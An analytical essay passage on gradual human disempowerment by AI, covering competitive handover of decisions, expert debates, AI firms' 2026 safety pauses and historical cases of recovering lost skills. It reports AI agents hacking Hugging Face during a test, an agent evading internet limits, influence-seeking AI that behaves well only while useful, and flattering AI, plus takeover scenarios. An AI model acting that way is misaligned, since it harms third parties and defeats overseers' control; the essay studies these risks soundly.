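More competitors make restraint harder. Suppose each handover still does 6 million of damage, but 20 banks share it equally. A bank then bears only 0.3 million of the damage from its own handover, so handing over earns it an extra 4.7 million instead of 2 million. If all 20 hand over, each still ends up with 8 million.

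A tax of more than 2 million on each handover would solve the two banks' problem. They could also promise each other to wait, but EU competition law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit technical development. A government would probably have to impose the restraint, and it might worry about losing business to countries without one.

### How institutions could stop needing people

In this example the banks' owners regret the result. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a loss that owners might not notice, because it falls on people in general. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) starts from the claim that the economy, the state and culture give people roughly what they want, though not always or fairly. People bring this about partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because these institutions can't run without them.

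Companies need workers and pay them wages. Workers spend those wages, so companies make things people want. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, who can stop paying, refuse orders or strike. Beliefs and customs spread through people, so a belief that makes its followers stop working or eating tends to die out.

AI could remove the need for people in the economy, government and culture. If software does most of the work, people earn less and companies have less reason to make what people want. A government that taxes data centres and uses machines as soldiers and clerks has less to fear from its citizens. If AI systems write most of what people read and increasingly exchange ideas with one another, a belief can spread even though it harms the people who hold it. Institutions also already reward some behaviour that harms people, as when a company makes money from an app its users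 can't stop using, and AI would get better at earning those rewards.

People who lose influence in one area can often use their influence in another to resist. Voters can get a company regulated, workers can bring down a government with a general strike, and journalists can expose both. Kulveit and colleagues expect these defences to weaken together. For example, a company with an AI workforce could lobby for looser rules. A government that depended on the company's taxes would be inclined to agree, while people without wages would struggle to pay for a campaign against the change. News and entertainment made by AI might also persuade many of them that the change was natural. People would still have votes and bank accounts, but these would have less and less effect on what happened.

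Researchers disagree about whether this has started. Kulveit and colleagues say the share of income that goes to workers has been very stable, which would mean that earlier machines left people's economic importance intact. But *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) reports that the share in the United States has fallen by about 19 per cent from its 1960 peak. A fall of that size would take a share of 65 per cent down to about 53. The paper attributes the decline to globalisation, automation and the rise of very large, profitable firms, all of which began well before today's AI. Workers' share of income can therefore fall for decades without workers losing the vote, so the decline only weakly supports the later steps of the argument.

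People may also lose influence before AI replaces them. *Who's in Charge?* suggests that people working alone will first compete with people who use AI assistants. If those who use assistants write faster and win customers, even though they let the assistants' values shape the result, work that matters to the economy and culture could drift away from what people value while people still hold all the jobs.

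### Two earlier accounts

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a slow catastrophe caused by training AI to "get what we can measure". For example, a police force can train a system to reduce reported crimes, which are easier to measure than safety. As such systems take over more of society, the measurements improve while people lose the ability to steer its direction. In the second part of his story, training produces systems that seek influence because it helps them succeed. They behave well as long as that benefits them, then many fail together in a crisis.

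In both parts of Christiano's account, the problem is that people have failed to give the AI the goals they intended. Kulveit and colleagues think the danger remains even if every system does what its developer wants and settles conflicts between users tolerably well. Better training methods would solve Christiano's problem, but a company with perfectly obedient software would still not need workers.

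Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, focused on competition in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). He tells stories in which humanity dies out although no single person or machine causes it. Companies automate their management and then the rest of their work, and trade more and more with one another. They gradually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water and farmland. Critch uses "robust agent-agnostic process" to mean a process that doesn't depend on any particular participant. If one company refuses to take part, another does the same work.

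Christiano objected that a company whose AI served its shareholders could automate fully, trade with the others and be just as efficient. He asked when it would use its resources against its shareholders' interests. The example of the banks suggests an answer. Shareholders may all want clean water, but if one company stops polluting, it bears the whole cost and protects only a little of the water.

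A law against polluting would normally solve that problem, so Critch's story also requires governments to fail to stop the pollution. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that governments might fail because they would depend on the automated companies and no longer on the people who need the water.

### Whether owners and leaders would keep control

Opinions differ widely on how likely this is. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, regards it as the default outcome even if developers solve alignment, and doubts that humans would survive it for long. Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks everyone could lose power to well-aligned AI, but guesses that this is about ten times less likely than either a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power among a few people.

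Davidson accepts that people may stop earning wages, but points out that they would still own the machines. If AI systems earned nothing, all income would go to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems earned wages, competition could drive those wages down to the cost of running the systems, because they are easy to copy, and governments could tax whatever remained. People would still decide what culture to pay for, even if AI produced all of it.

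He doesn't think handover is necessarily bad either. People are often selfish and incompetent, so refusing to give decisions to an AI that reliably served their interests could be a grave mistake. By this standard, people would have real control if they got outcomes they would endorse, whoever made the decisions. But they would still have lost some of their agency if they could no longer change those outcomes, even if the outcomes were good.

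Kulveit replied in the comments that owners and taxpayers both depend on a state that enforces the rules, so people would rely more on the state just as it stopped needing them. Davidson asked why this would differ from today, when property already depends on the state. Another reply was that someone who loses her savings today can go back to work, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. That seems right, and in an economy without wages nearly everyone would be in the pensioner's position.

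A commenter also said that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Davidson's defenders answered that these investment rules restrict AI systems at least as much as people, so the rules would make a few investors richer without giving power to machines.

Kulveit also doubts that legal ownership guarantees real control, and gives the example of Britain's tax authority, which is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Kings once decided what to collect and could spend the money, but now have almost no say in either. A commenter objected that kings didn't lose power quietly. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later kings gave way with those examples in mind. The history therefore looks more like a series of takeovers than a gradual loss of power. It still shows that a title can survive long after the power is gone,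 but not that the power can be lost without a conflict.

Davidson and Kulveit also disagree about whom an institution's AI would serve. Davidson can't see how the presidents of the United States and China and the heads of a few AI companies would lose power if their AI told them the truth. In his view, they would see the danger coming and change the AI's goals. Kulveit expects a government's AI to serve the government as an institution, with officials approving whatever it proposes. He thinks an AI that served the president personally would turn a republic into a dictatorship, and that both the state and its citizens would resist this.

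The factual question is whether owners and office-holders can still change what is done in their name when they understand little of it and nobody needs their work. Pension funds are some evidence that ownership alone is not enough. Millions of people own shares through them, but the fund managers usually cast the votes, and few savers know how the managers vote. But savers seldom have a strong reason to intervene, whereas a president about to lose power would have one.

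Davidson also expects leaders to cooperate, because there are few of them and they would face the same choice repeatedly. The two banks show why repetition helps. Suppose each promises to keep people for as long as the other does. A bank that breaks the promise earns 2 million more in the first year and 2 million less in every later year. This pays only if the bank values each year's profit at less than half of the previous year's. But the promise is worth little if a bank can't tell that its rival has cheated, or goes out of business before it finds out.

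Davidson then tried to make the best case against his own view. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies, several competing blocs of countries, and AI that doesn't seek power but doesn't fully serve people either. In this scenario, customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the danger, so companies stop selling honest AI. Countries can't make a deal because each would have to let the other's AI inspect its own, and neither trusts the other's AI to do that. He found this more convincing than he had expected but still unlikely, since people would have strong reasons to want honest advice. Someone replying to his post added that even willing partners may fail to agree on how to divide the gains from cooperating.

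He also thinks people can respond to gradual problems as they appear, with the help of better information and better AI. This depends on how gradual the change is. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical model of how firms combine people and machines, describes two cases. In one, firms gradually reduce their share of human workers as AI improves. In the other, each firm already uses only people or only machines, and a further improvement in AI makes the machine-only firms cheaper and suddenly drives the human-only firms out of business. People would have much less warning in the second case.

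One commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* agreed with Davidson that power is more likely to end up with a few people than with none. The two outcomes might feel much the same to an ordinary citizen, but they would need different remedies. Spreading the ownership of AI widely would help against a small ruling group, but it would worsen the bankers' dilemma because more competitors would have to coordinate.

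### Whether people had control to lose

In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?*, the economist Tyler Cowen called the argument one of the smarter ones he had seen, but he was far from convinced. He asks when humans were ever in control. He expects many people to own AI, because others can copy a good model cheaply. He sees no serious case that AI systems would collude against humans, and thinks those in China and America are unlikely to work together. He adds that one person has almost no bargaining power against a society united against her, with or without AI, but that societies hardly ever unite in that way, and he expects checks and balances to last.

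His point about collusion misses part of the argument. The two banks never collude, and they end up worse off because they can't agree. Rival AI systems in China and America could weaken people's influence in the same way, if each government felt it had to rely on its own. Cowen's lone individual is also safer today because society consists of people like her, whose work others need. If nobody needed that work, mutual restraint between AI systems might protect the systems but not her.

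His first question is harder to answer, and some people ask it because they are more worried than Kulveit. If institutions already serve people badly, they may be less able to correct the course of AI than the argument assumes. In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Gilens and Page (2014) examined 1,779 policy questions from 1981 to 2002. They found that average citizens had little or no independent influence after accounting for what rich people and organised interests wanted. Average citizens still often got their way, because they often agreed with the rich. The National Center for Education Statistics has also reported that the share of American adults at the lowest levels of literacy rose from 19 per cent in 2017 to 28 per cent in 2023. That trend is not reassuring, though literacy is only a rough guide to whether people can supervise their institutions.

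None of this refutes Kulveit and colleagues, who say only that institutions are fairly well aligned with people. Being needed might guarantee people minimal protection but not a real say in decisions. One defender of their argument noted that even terrible governments have mostly not killed or starved a large fraction of their citizens. But need has not always protected people. The Khmer Rouge depended on forced labour, yet about a fifth of Cambodians or more died under their rule.

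The argument depends on how much of people's present influence comes from the need for their work, rather than from law, habit or other people's goodwill. States funded by oil are the nearest test, because they can fund themselves without taxing much work. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on the use of AI, compares them to a future state funded by AI revenue. It says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is plainly wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Those two governments spend a great deal on their citizens but give them little political power. This suggests that people whose work the state doesn't need might live comfortably, but only for as long as their rulers chose.

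Even the effect on political power is uncertain. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, found that oil-rich states tend to be less democratic. But Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over long periods and found no sign that oil had made them less democratic. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. If institutions built earlier can survive a change in where a government's money comes from, it makes sense for governments to pass the tax before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens, as *Position* recommends.

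### Slow adoption and resistance

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that the change will be fast enough to overwhelm institutions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they distinguish the invention of better AI from its adoption, which can happen only as people and organisations change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners first had to rearrange their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades too, and a growing share of people's work to consist of controlling AI.

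Narayanan and Kapoor count limits on what a system may do, audits and automatic cut-offs as forms of control, along with approving each action. They also think competition can favour control, since a company loses money if its AI makes serious mistakes. Self-driving car firms with poor safety records, such as Cruise, have left the market. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) similarly finds that the labour-market evidence doesn't show human work disappearing. It describes a shift towards supervision, judgement, taking responsibility and overriding machines when necessary.

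AI may be spreading faster than electricity did, judging by the Census figures on large American companies, but these figures don't measure how quickly people are handing decisions to it.

The oversight experiments give reason to doubt that the people in these new jobs would change the outcome, since most testers approved a clearly dangerous command. Crashes are also easy to see and to blame on someone, but a lender that wrongly turns down good borrowers may never find out. Competition therefore gives the lender much less reason to pay for careful supervision. Narayanan and Kapoor's view is strongest for work where mistakes quickly become expensive to whoever made them.

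Resistance could slow adoption further or change its direction. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes matters worse. In their account, society moves towards disaster without serious opposition, although people have often organised against new technologies or used them in ways their makers didn't expect. People also act on what they expect to happen. A rumour that a bank will fail can make customers withdraw their money and cause the failure. Fear of AI could likewise lead to strikes, laws or violence well before AI could do what people feared.

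Jedlička claims only that history might branch, reverse or jump, not that the result would be good. Opposition in one country could lead another to press ahead. If Kulveit is right, timing also matters, because a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers. Useful evidence would show whether people organise while they still have that power, and whether they win anything that lasts.

### What AI companies did in 2026

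AI companies compete as fiercely as any, so their attempts at restraint test whether competition makes restraint impossible. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This resembles the reasoning of a bank that won't wait unless its rival does.

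OpenAI delayed some of its training in the summer of 2026 despite competitive pressure. In July, during a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that it held back its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August.

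A month later OpenAI stopped again, after an agent in training got round limits on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), reported that the company had also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

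So even a leading company with enormous sums at stake can sometimes pause despite competition. But these pauses don't show that a company will give up an advantage for the common good. OpenAI's agents had attacked another business, and a model that ignores its limits is a poor product. As in the example of the two banks, OpenAI had its own interests to weigh, and the incidents made going ahead less attractive, perhaps enough that stopping was the better choice whatever its rivals did. Its rivals carried on. Reuters reported the launch of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and 9to5Google the announcement of Google's Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September.

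Some company leaders now ask for the kind of agreement that would solve a prisoner's dilemma. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Over 1,100 employees of AI firms have also asked for ways to slow down. These requests suggest that many people in the industry want more restraint than they expect one company to manage alone. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

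Governments have done little so far to make such restraint binding. On 29 September, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that provides for internal controls and outside auditors. The same week, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo. The United States and China have also agreed to hold talks on AI, with the next exchange due by November.

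All of this concerns the companies that develop AI. A bank or a ministry could keep handing decisions to models it already had while OpenAI's training was on hold. A closer test of the competition argument would be whether an industry holds back from a profitable use of AI when the harm falls mostly on others and no accident has forced it to stop.

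## Whether people could take the decisions back

An industry that handed its decisions to AI could still take them back later. Companies and governments often reverse bad decisions, so the handover would be a catastrophe rather than a recoverable mistake only if something prevented them from reversing it.

### What would count as irreversible

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sets a strict standard. People would have to lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and permanently lose every realistic means of regaining it. Dependence on machines or a temporary loss of control would not be enough. Failure to recover control by some date would not prove that people never could. Anyone who claims the loss is permanent has to explain why the realistic means of recovery would remain unavailable.

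The paper also divides the total risk of a permanent loss into two parts:

total risk = P(disaster) × P(permanent loss, given the disaster) + P(permanent loss without a disaster)

Gradual disempowerment belongs in the last term, the chance of permanent loss without any disaster. The paper gives no estimates. If the chance of a disaster were 10 per cent, the chance that it led to permanent loss 5 per cent, and the chance of permanent loss without any disaster 2 per cent, the total chance of permanent loss would be 2.5 per cent. An estimate based only on how likely disasters are and how well people recover from them would leave out four-fifths of that risk.

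The standard is right for judging a claim of permanence, but it is hard to use. A loss that lasted two hundred years would be permanent for everyone who lived through it, even if their descendants recovered. Nobody can observe that a loss will last forever, but an organisation can estimate how long it would need to take a decision back if it started today, and check whether that time is growing.

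### Four barriers to return

People may no longer know how to do the work. How long it takes to relearn depends on how many people are left to teach it. Suppose a bank wants 100 officers who can judge a loan without software, and each expert can train two beginners in two years. The number of experts then triples every two years. If the bank starts with five experts, it has 135 after six years. If it starts with one, it has only 81 after eight years and passes 100 by year ten, when it has 243. Losing four of its last five experts would therefore delay the bank by four years. If it lost the fifth as well, it would have to work out the skill again from records and trial and error. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, someone with no skill can never relearn, but that result comes from the form of their equation.

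Even if people know how to do the work, stopping the machines might cause immediate harm. If a hospital switched off the software that manages its drug orders, patients could die within hours. The hospital can usually avoid this by building a replacement first and changing over one ward at a time, which might take a year or two. A whole economy might need decades. The harm is hardest to avoid when a machine has to stop at once, for instance because it is doing damage. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that an organisation can keep both the legal right to intervene and physical access to the machine, yet the consequences of using them may be too severe. Switching off one system may also not stop the process if other copies are running or people have already acted on its output.

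Perhaps nobody will want to take the decisions back. A scandal could change that within days, or it may never change. This lack of desire isn't always a problem, since few people want to go back to washing clothes by hand, and people who understand an arrangement and could leave it still have their agency. It becomes a barrier when people would want the decisions back if they knew what they had lost, but they have never known anything else or get all their information from the machines.

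The last barrier is that the people who want to take decisions back lack the power to do so. Applicants whom a bank wrongly rejects can't change its software, and the managers who can may profit from it. Courts, elections and strikes, if they still work, can overcome such resistance in months or years. The resistance may last indefinitely if rulers no longer need anyone's labour, or if AI systems would have to agree to give up power, as in the end state that RAND describes.

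### Know-how that people rebuilt

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in the W76, a nuclear warhead carried by American submarines. The US government made it in the 1980s and kept few records of the process, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors. The production plant closed in the 1990s. When the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began refurbishing the warheads in 2000, almost all the staff who knew how to make Fogbank had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant remained.

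NNSA recognised the danger at the start. It planned to open a new factory by March 2005, which would leave two years to relearn the process. Meanwhile it would experiment in the pilot plant and consider a substitute material. But the factory opened about a year late, and the pilot plant's funding ran out for a time after 2003. NNSA had dropped the substitute early, partly because it was confident it could make something it had made before. In March 2007 it discovered problems with the final batches. The first refurbished warhead was ready in September 2008, a year late.

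The extra cost was $69 million: $22 million to fix the production problems, $23 million for a substitute after all, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant on stand-by and its technicians in practice for a year.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation objects that the delay shows terrible management, not a lack of expertise. It is right about the management, since GAO also thinks NNSA might have avoided the delay by following its own plan. But GAO also clearly says that the knowledge was gone, and NNSA had expected to need two years to relearn the process even if nothing went wrong.

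Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*, which describes the crisis as exaggerated, cites an article from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained" (2009). The article traced the trouble to a modern cleaning step that removed an impurity from one of the ingredients, which Fogbank turned out to need. Fogbank's makers in the 1980s had not known that the impurity mattered, so even complete records and a full staff of veterans might not have prevented the problem. The engineers found the answer because they had a laboratory, money, and old samples to compare with the new ones.

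The US Navy had an easier task when it returned to celestial navigation, which finds a ship's position from the sun and stars. KSL's *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation* reports that the Navy ended all fleet training in it in 2006, after satellite navigation had made it seem unnecessary, and restored the training for ships' navigators in 2011. The Naval Academy, which educates future officers, resumed teaching it in the summer of 2015. The Navy was worried about cyber attacks, and Arneson (2015), in *Charting a New Course*, also mentions electrical faults and satellite failures.

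The Navy could draw on people outside its ranks who had kept the skill. The US Merchant Marine Academy, which trains civilian ships' officers, had never stopped teaching it and helped the Naval Academy rebuild its course, according to Laursen's *U.S. Navy Midshipmen Returning to the Sextant* (2015). The Coast Guard Academy had also dropped the subject, but only from 2005 to 2008, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Instill Fundamentals Seamanship and Navigation*.

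The return was also less complete than the headlines suggested. Ocean Navigator, a sailing magazine, found that the Naval Academy's new teaching was three hours of theory within a broader course, and that students did not learn to use a sextant, the instrument that measures the height of a star above the horizon. Arneson adds that nearly 600 students a year get some practical experience on summer cruises. Officers at the Navy's Surface Warfare School received 26 hours, including practice with the sextant. Three hours of theory would not prepare someone to navigate a ship home. But the Navy wanted celestial navigation only as a backup to satellites, and a few practised navigators on each ship may be enough for that.

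### A skill that may have stayed lost

The best-known example of a permanent loss of skills comes from Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Archaeologists have found bone tools and fish remains at older sites on the island, but both largely disappear from the record between about 4,000 and 3,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the islanders had a much smaller range of tools than people on the mainland and did not eat scaled fish.

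The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed an explanation in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). In his model, everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous one. Most fall short, but a few do better by luck or insight, and a larger population has more chances of producing such a person. The average skill changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

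where α is how far a typical copy falls short, β is how much the copies vary, and N is the number of learners. Skill holds steady when N equals e raised to the power (α/β − 0.577). For an easy skill with α/β = 6, that is about 230 people. For a hard one with α/β = 9, it is about 4,550. An isolated population of 4,000 would keep the easy skill and slowly lose the hard one, although nobody in it was less able or less willing than their ancestors.

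Critics dispute both the model and the history. In "Left Out in the Cold" (1979), Harry Allen had already argued that the islanders made a sensible choice in giving up fish for fattier food such as seals. In *Population Size Does Not Explain Past Changes in Cultural Complexity* (2016), Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued that neither the models nor the archaeological evidence support a general link between population size and technology. Henrich and colleagues published a reply. The timing is also a problem for Henrich's explanation, because bone tools lasted for thousands of years after the island was cut off. Fish bones can't show whether the islanders forgot how to fish or stopped wanting to.

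*The Cultural Niche* (2011), by Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Henrich, describes a clearer case from Greenland. In the 1820s an epidemic struck the Polar Inuit and killed many of the older people who knew how to make kayaks, bows and fish spears. The survivors plainly needed these things but went without them for about forty years. They learned to make them again when other Inuit arrived from Baffin Island in the 1860s.

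AI could reduce the number of learners (N) without anybody dying, because fewer people would try to learn. But books and video recordings, which neither the Tasmanians nor the Polar Inuit had, reduce the amount of skill lost in copying (α).

### A decision system that a government withdrew

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a simple calculation rather than AI, but it shows how long a harmful automated system can stay in use even when people could easily switch it off. The scheme was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the scheme averaged income over a longer period. Someone who earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year and then lost her job appeared to have earned 1,000 a fortnight all year, including the months when she was rightly claiming benefits. The scheme then demanded money back. The Royal Commission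 into the Robodebt Scheme found that this method was neither accurate nor lawful.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2015 | The scheme begins as a pilot |
| End of 2016 | Heavy public criticism |
| November 2019 | The government stops raising debts from averaged income alone |
| 2020 | It settles a class action and cancels the debts based on averaging |
| 2022 | Victims receive about A$112 million |
| June 2026 | The Federal Court approves a further A$475 million |
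| Mid-2028 | Expected start of payments to victims who chose an individual assessment |

The last three rows come from Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Victims who chose a fixed sum were due to receive it between October 2026 and March 2027. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Australia's Robodebt scheme* reports that the government wrongly collected A$746 million from 381,000 people and later refunded it. The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* puts total redress at about A$2.4 billion, compared with the A$1.7 billion the scheme was supposed to bring in.

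Officials still knew how to check a person's income, and stopping the scheme would have harmed nobody. It survived three years of public criticism because the people with the power to end it preferred to continue, and those who wanted it ended were mostly poor people with little influence. It ended because Australia still had courts, lawyers willing to bring a class action, and a free press. Without these, it might have continued for much longer, even though the calculation was simple.

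Ending the scheme did not undo all its effects. Mothers told the Royal Commission about sons who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. Some decisions to suspend welfare payments also remained automated after the scheme ended, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* noted.

### Companies that brought people back

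Reversals have been much quicker at companies that replaced staff with AI and regretted it. In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer-service jobs because an AI voice system was reducing the number of calls. The staff union said calls were increasing and took the bank to an employment tribunal. In August the bank apologised, admitted it still needed the jobs, and let the workers stay.

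Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in early 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had paid too much attention to cost, that quality had suffered, and that it was hiring people again. But Klarna kept the assistant and later said it was doing the work of more than 850 agents. The company had reversed the change only in part, so that customers could reach a person if they wanted one.

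Both companies had made the change recently, so they could easily find people with the necessary skills. Customers or staff could also complain directly to the company, which had its own reasons to listen. A bank that tried to bring back credit officers twenty years after the last one retired would have neither advantage.

### What happens when AI stops working

An outage tests whether people can work without AI at short notice. ChatGPT failed for many users for much of 10 June 2025, but nobody seems to have measured how well they coped. *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* (2024), by Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao, found that people traded fewer shares during earlier ChatGPT outages. Some investors apparently waited rather than read the news themselves. That shows they relied on ChatGPT, but not that they had lost the ability to do without it, since most investors lose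 little by waiting a few hours.

Italy had a longer test in the spring of 2023, when its data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline there for about four weeks. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries. In their first analysis, output in Italy fell by about half over two working days and then recovered, while more people there began using tools that get around internet blocks. In a later analysis with more data, experienced programmers became less productive at routine tasks, but less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code. In both analyses, the programmers could still program during the ban. But ChatGPT had existed for only four months and could do far less than today's agents, so a similar ban now might have quite different effects.

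An attack on Ireland's public health system is more informative about essential services, although it did not involve AI. In May 2021 criminals encrypted the system's data, and managers switched off all its computers. Hospitals cancelled many appointments and treated the most urgent patients with pen and paper. According to PwC's *Conti Cyber Attack on the HSE* (2021), technicians did not finish recovering the servers until September. Doctors could keep working because the computers stored and transmitted information but did not make diagnoses.

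### How far these cases carry over

These recoveries depended on resources that a general handover could remove. NNSA had a pilot plant and laboratories, the Navy had the Merchant Marine Academy, and the Polar Inuit had neighbours to learn from. If every bank in the world used a few similar models to judge loans, no bank could relearn the skill from another. Written records would survive, but the Fogbank engineers' trouble shows that they can leave out something essential.

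But people have rebuilt skills with less help than that. Stone Age toolmaking died out in Europe thousands of years ago, and the toolmakers left no instructions. In the twentieth century, archaeologists such as François Bordes and Don Crabtree worked out many of the techniques by breaking stones and comparing the pieces with ancient ones. A worldwide handover would probably also be incomplete. Some countries would refuse, and hobbyists would keep practising many skills, though perhaps not judging loans. So a loss of knowledge seems unlikely to be permanent as long as people have time, materials and a reason to relearn.

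The Fogbank engineers worked for an agency that wanted their material, and the Navy could change its own course requirements, so neither had to take power back from anyone. Robodebt is the closest of these cases to a struggle over power, since the scheme ran for about four years even though the technical problem was trivial. This suggests that the argument that people could never take the decisions back has to depend mainly on people losing power. People who kept the authority and the means to act could spend decades relearning and rebuilding, but if they lost both, knowing how to do the work might not help.

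Lost knowledge could still make a loss of power more likely, because a government that can't run a service without its AI supplier can't credibly threaten to leave and is in a poor position to refuse the supplier's demands. The barriers may therefore be much harder to overcome together than separately, though none of these cases tests that combination.

### AI as a keeper of skills

One reply is that AI can preserve what people forget. A stored model would still be available after human experts retire, and it could teach thousands of beginners at once. In the bank's calculation, where each expert trains two people every two years, such a teacher would remove the shortage almost immediately. People can learn from machines, as shown by the physics students with an AI tutor and the Go professionals who improved by studying with superhuman programs.

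People might want to take decisions back because they no longer trust the AI, but if they had to relearn the skills from it, they would struggle as beginners to notice when it misled them. They could compare several models from different developers, though models trained on similar data may share the same mistakes. They could also test what they had learned in practice, which is quicker for some skills than others. A navigator finds out at the end of a voyage whether she reached port, but someone who learned from AI how to judge applicants for parole might wait years to find out whether the lessons were sound.

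An AI teacher also has to be available when people need it, and a cyber attack or a dispute with a supplier could cut off the lessons along with the AI's other work. A country could keep copies of older models on its own computers, with enough tested teaching material to use them. This would work better for skills that people have written about at length than for those that depend on touch or on something nobody has noticed, as with the impurity in Fogbank.

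People would also have to want AI to teach them. In the fraction trials, most people with an assistant mainly asked it for answers. If an AI could teach anyone to judge a loan, people would probably still have it judge loans for them, unless somebody paid them to learn.

### Keeping a way back

Keeping some people in practice costs less than recreating a skill. Suppose the bank receives 1,000 loan applications a day and would need 100 officers to judge them all by hand. In an emergency it might handle only the most urgent tenth, which would take ten officers. To be sure of having ten available, it keeps 20 people in reserve, who do other jobs but judge loans without the software one day a week. Their practice takes as much time as four full-time jobs. If the software never came back, the 20 could also train new officers. At the rate assumed earlier, the bank would have 60 officers after two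 years and 180 after four.

Four salaries out of 100 is a modest cost, but a rival that pays none still has an advantage, so competition would tend to eliminate the reserve unless a regulator required every bank to keep one. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks since January 2025, already requires them to test their continuity plans and prepare exit strategies for outside technology that supports critical functions. But a bank could probably comply by arranging to switch from one AI supplier to another, which would protect it if a single supplier failed but would not ensure that anyone at the bank could still judge a loan.

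A written procedure is of little use until people have tried it. The bank could switch the software off for a day without warning and record how many loans its reserve judged, how many it got wrong, and how long it took to start. The drill should include some staff who joined after the software arrived, since they may never have learned the work. It should also exclude anything that would fail along with the software, such as a login system from the same supplier. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that safeguards that look separate can fail together if they depend on the same thing. It also notes that backups can make matters worse. Extra copies of an AI system keep a service going if one machine breaks, but if the system itself is the problem, people have more copies to find and stop.

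Somebody must also have the authority to switch the system off and know when to do so. Drills can reveal, for example, that a night manager doesn't know whether she may stop the software without calling head office. Fast systems may need automatic limits that act before a person can, such as one that blocks loans if approvals suddenly double.

Drills are less useful against people who have the authority and don't want to give decisions back. An expiry date is one possible safeguard. A law could let a ministry delegate certain decisions to AI for five years, after which they would return to officials unless the legislature voted to renew the arrangement. Those who wanted to continue would have to win a vote, and the ministry would have to keep enough officials for the vote to be a real choice. But renewal can become routine. In the United States, a national emergency lapses after a year unless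 the president renews it. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and he and every president since have renewed it.
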